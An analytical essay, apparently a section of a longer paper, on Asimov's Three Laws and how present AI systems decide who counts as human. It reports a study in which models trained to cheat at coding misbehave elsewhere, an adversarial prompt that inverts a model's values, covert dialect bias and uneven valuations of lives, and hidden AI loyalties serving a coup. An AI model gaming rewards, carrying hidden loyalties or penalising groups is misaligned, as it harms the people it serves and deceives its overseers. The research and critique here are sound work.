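Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* objects that the Laws are a fictional plot device. Bostrom suspects that Asimov designed them to fail in interesting ways, and Goertzel says that this was their purpose. If so, their failure on Solaria is evidence about how Asimov wrote stories rather than about engineering.

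Asimov himself took the Three Laws seriously. In a 1981 magazine piece that Dvorsky quotes, he said he expected people to use them once robots were flexible enough to choose among courses of action, and he called them the only way for rational people to deal with robots. According to *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, he later explained them as principles for any tool, which should be safe to use, do its job and stay intact.

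However, Asimov's opinion does not make his plots evidence, and the objection does weaken Clarke's conclusion. We cannot estimate how often rules would go wrong from stories written to show them going wrong. The argument in premises uses the Solaria episode only to show that perfect obedience and murder are compatible, and a consistent story is enough to show that. The argument's other premises would be just as plausible if Asimov had never written the novel.

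### Learned values and whose wishes count

The last objection accepts the argument but holds that it applies to every method of making AI safe, not just to rules, because each has to settle whom it will protect. A system that learns human values still needs to know whose values to learn, and *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* acknowledges that such a system needs at least a definition of "human values".

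The long-standing proposal in that field is Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, published in 2004. Under it, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes then agreed. This rules out Solaria's policy in principle, because the AI would follow the wishes of humanity rather than those of its programmers or one nation. But the AI has to identify who is human before it can work out what humanity wants. It needs some way to handle infants, people in comas and Asimov's Solarians, who are hermaphrodites with an extra organ in the brain. Yudkowsky argues in *Magical Categories* that neither labelled examples nor written definitions can convey such a boundary completely.

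Advocates of learned values can answer that their systems could correct an early mistake. Helm favours methods that let a system recover from bad initial programming and still reach sound principles. Goertzel would give a machine a flexible ethical sense and treat rules as a rough guide to using it. A robot built on either plan might notice how much D.G. resembled the people it already protected and revise its definition of "human", which Landaree could not do.

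Whether correction works depends on whom the system consults. If it bases its corrections only on what Solarians would want on reflection, D.G. has no say. With more knowledge, the Solarians might decide that outsiders deserve protection, or they might remain as hostile as Bander. Errors about who counts are unusual because the people best placed to point them out are the ones the system has no reason to consult.

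The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who uses Solaria to show that learned values are safer than rules. Written rules even have an advantage, because a stranger can read a written definition but may have to infer a learned one by observing whom the machine attacks, as Daneel did with Landaree's.

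## Who counts as human in present AI systems

Asimov's roboticists built the Three Laws into their robots, but for decades real engineers could see no way to do the same. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists asked about the Laws in 2009 objected that they were in English, which nobody knew how to program. Large language models have removed that obstacle. A developer can now put a rule in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, without defining "human", because the model will normally take the words in their ordinary sense.

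### A pointer to a learned concept

The post *Constitutional AI Alignment* argues that this solves much of the old problem. It accepts Yudkowsky's view that human values are too complicated to fit into a short wish, but says that a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) already understands human morality in many cultural versions. Its designers need only a "verbal pointer", a phrase that picks out the right part of what the model has learned. Even an instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible works surprisingly well. A longer text, such as the constitution of about 22,000 words that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, adds nuance.

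The argument is persuasive for the word "human". The text that trains a language model is far more varied than what a robot learns on one Solarian estate. It describes foreigners, babies, people in comas and people who cannot speak, and its writers call them all human. A model given D.G.'s story would easily classify him as human. The post's draft principles go further, extending an AI's love to all humans without preference and to their descendants, "whatever they might become", which would cover even the altered Solarians of *Foundation and Earth*.

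According to the post, what a model learns from text contains contradictions. For example, vampires exist in fiction but not in fact. Writers have also contradicted one another about people, and a model learns from both declarations of universal rights and defences of slavery. A brief reference to "humans" will usually pick out the modern sense of the word, but some contexts could favour an older, narrower one.

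A model can also define "human" to include every person and still treat some people worse in its decisions, so the definition it applies can be narrower than the one it gives.

*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) used the Three Laws as a pointer of this kind. Training a language model to cheat at coding tasks can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář trained a small model this way but added a "conscience" step, in which the model checked its own output against a version of the Laws and then learned to avoid whatever failed. Its alignment score, as judged by a larger model, did not fall. The results barely changed when Kolář replaced the Laws with a version that included the Zeroth Law, with "what would Jesus do?" or with a question about what a law-abiding, reasonable person would do.

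This supports the post, because very different phrases seem to have led the model to the same learned ideas. It also suggests that the result depended mostly on the model's existing judgment and little on the wording of the Laws. If that judgment undervalued some group of people, a self-check that relied on it would probably miss the fault.

### Testing written rules

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV Benchmark to measure how well such rules work for robots. They use "robot constitution" to mean a set of written principles given to an AI model that controls a robot or judges its actions. They took still images from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks, then had AI models add hazards, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and write instructions for each scene. They also used injury reports from American hospitals and a set of ethical dilemmas. The model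 under test decides whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates that constitution. Its alignment rate is the percentage of its answers that match those of human raters.

The researchers ran each test in two modes. In adversary mode, they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still strictly obey any constitution. This imitates a robot whose underlying model someone has corrupted.

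In a companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions that machines face in 824 films, television programmes, novels and science books, and write alternative choices for each. Three raters labelled the 264 answers to 51 of the resulting questions, and the main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The machines' decisions in the original stories matched the raters' views only 21.2% of the time. Both studies used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, for the results below.

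| Benchmark | Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| ASIMOV | Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| ASIMOV | 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| SciFi | None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| SciFi | Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| SciFi | Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| SciFi | 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

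The best result on the ASIMOV Benchmark, averaged across its two modes, is 84.3%, for a constitution that a model generated from images and then amended. The Three Laws average 75.1%, against 58.6% for no constitution. In normal mode, the Laws add only 1.5 percentage points and the best constitution about four, so most of the benefit comes in the other mode, where the model's own judgment has been turned against its users. The comparison also somewhat favours constitutions because, as both studies acknowledge, a model without one has to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction is desirable.

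*SciFi-Benchmark* reports that constitutions raise alignment from 79.4% to 95.8%, and from 23.3% to 92.3% under the adversarial prompt, but no single constitution achieved both improvements. The Three Laws reached 95.8% after an AI model had amended them once, and that version did much worse than Asimov's original under the adversarial prompt. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that general rules leave more to the model's own sense of good and bad, which the adversarial prompt reverses. An amendment in the ASIMOV study may show how this happens. Taken literally, the First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires it to minimise harm instead. This rule is more sensible than a flat ban on injury, but it requires more judgment.

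The amendment fixes a problem with the word "harm", which critics of the Laws have usually attacked. Neither study reports a test of who counts as human. *The Naked Sun*, *Robots and Empire* and *Foundation and Earth* are among the 824 works in *SciFi-Benchmark*, but the scored questions come from six other works, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In those two, Skynet and HAL endanger people without doubting that those people are human.

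In a live demonstration of the ASIMOV work, a model with a rule against harming living things correctly objected when a user proposed to cut a hand. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the second objection as a moral judgment on which people disagree, not as a failure. The model's working definition of "living thing" was still broader than many people who cook would want, and nobody could have discovered that by reading the rule.

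Researchers could test for the Solarian fault by keeping each instruction the same and changing only the accent, nationality or disability of the person it affects. A model that agrees with human raters 90% of the time might make most of its mistakes about one group, and the overall score would not reveal it.

They could also copy the Solarians by adding a line to the constitution that says "human" means only the residents of one place, then asking whether an instruction to injure a visitor violates the First Law. The adversarial prompt doesn't test this, because it reverses good and bad without changing who counts as human. A language model might reject the false definition because it has learned the ordinary one, which would be an advance on Landaree. It might also follow the definition, as readers follow the definitions clause of a contract. This matters because constitutions are easy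 to edit. Sermanet and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a hospital and a factory need different rules, and they want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it.

Elijah Baley's poisoning problem also remains. If a robot has no reliable information about the world, someone can hand it a bomb and tell it to deliver a cake, and the researchers accept that no constitution would prevent this.

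### Unequal treatment without a written exclusion

Landaree judged people by how they spoke, and some language models have done so too. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models passages in African American English and in standard American English, and asked for judgments about the speakers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were more likely to convict those speakers and to sentence them to death. The same models made much more favourable statements when asked openly about Black people. The most advanced model in the study was GPT-4, so current models may behave differently, but the results show that a model can learn to penalise a way of speaking even when nobody has written a rule against its speakers.

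Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for unequal treatment by nationality. They repeatedly gave a model two possible states of the world and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model picks it. For *N* lives in country *X*, they fitted the curve

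U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the choices. Lives in two countries trade at the rate that makes their utilities equal. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of lives in *X* that equal one life in *Y* is exp((b_Y − b_X)/a).

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In the formula above, this means the two constants differ by about 2.3 times *a*, and doubling that difference would raise the rate to a hundred to one. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It is hard to believe that an American company chose this ranking. If the ranking is real, training produced an inequality that the makers did not intend.

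*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) attributes the ranking to the forced choice. Its experiment asked GPT-4o whose lives it would favour in pairs of countries from the same set, on a scale either with or without a neutral midpoint. The model again favoured some countries when there was no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair when there was one.

This is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4o held a firm view about the worth of Americans. The forced choices still have some meaning, because a neutral option also lets a model give the socially approved answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny any such preference if asked outright. A rescue robot that can carry only one person has no neutral option. If it consistently breaks ties in favour of one nationality, people of other nationalities are in more danger, whatever it says about equality.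 Another doubt is that the original question was about states of the world, so a model might be responding to what a death in a particular country suggests about conditions there rather than to the value of the life.

Tests on newer models suggest that such rankings are less stable than *Utility Engineering* implied. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave the same choices to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five settings. The models were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Outcomes about human life, which covered seven regions of the world, were among the less stable.

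For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings. Trhlik and colleagues cannot say whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user expected. Either way, an auditor cannot rely on a single setting, because a model that passes a fairness test in one may fail it in another. Landaree would presumably have applied her accent test in any room of the estate, so one careful trial could have exposed it.

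*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, published under the pseudonym Arctotherium, tested newer models with a similar method and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The objection about forced choices applies here too.

There is also some doubt that these rankings affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ranked outcomes by a model's choices, then told the model that success at a task would bring about either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake found the model's work no better when the outcome was high-ranked. A model that "prefers" one nationality may therefore not work harder on its behalf. But the experiment measured effort, while the rankings record choices, and a robot deciding whom to rescue first is making a choice.

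None of this evidence shows a model denying that someone is human. Unequal treatment differs in kind from exclusion. At an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, American lives still have value, and enough of them would outweigh any given number of Japanese lives. Landaree gave D.G. no weight, so a thousand visitors like him would also have counted for nothing. The models that recommended harsher sentences for some defendants still treated them as people on trial. An unequal ranking could lead to deaths when a machine has to choose between people, but the First Law would still forbid a robot from attacking those it ranks lowest.

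### AI loyal to a few people

The Solarians excluded outsiders on purpose, and the closest present concern is about whom an AI system obeys. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a country. People who attempt this have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to that leader. The loyalty might be open, or developers might hide it in systems that a government or army later adopts. A few people could also gain a decisive advantage by keeping the most capable systems to themselves.

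The proposed safeguards aim to prevent any small group from having that much control. Developers would set rules against helping with an illegitimate seizure of power and apply them to their own executives. Independent experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and stronger security would make tampering harder. Developers would also disclose more about what their systems can do and share access more widely, and governments would avoid relying on a single supplier. Like Clarke's audits, these measures give people other than the makers a way to find the fault.

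Solarian engineers had to change the meaning of "human" because they could not remove the First Law. Present AI systems have no such law in their architecture, so a developer who wanted an AI to serve a few people could train it to put those people's orders first. The AI could follow those orders while recognising everyone it harmed as human. The plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* would also use their AI against fellow citizens, whereas the Solarians turned their robots on foreigners who landed on their planet.
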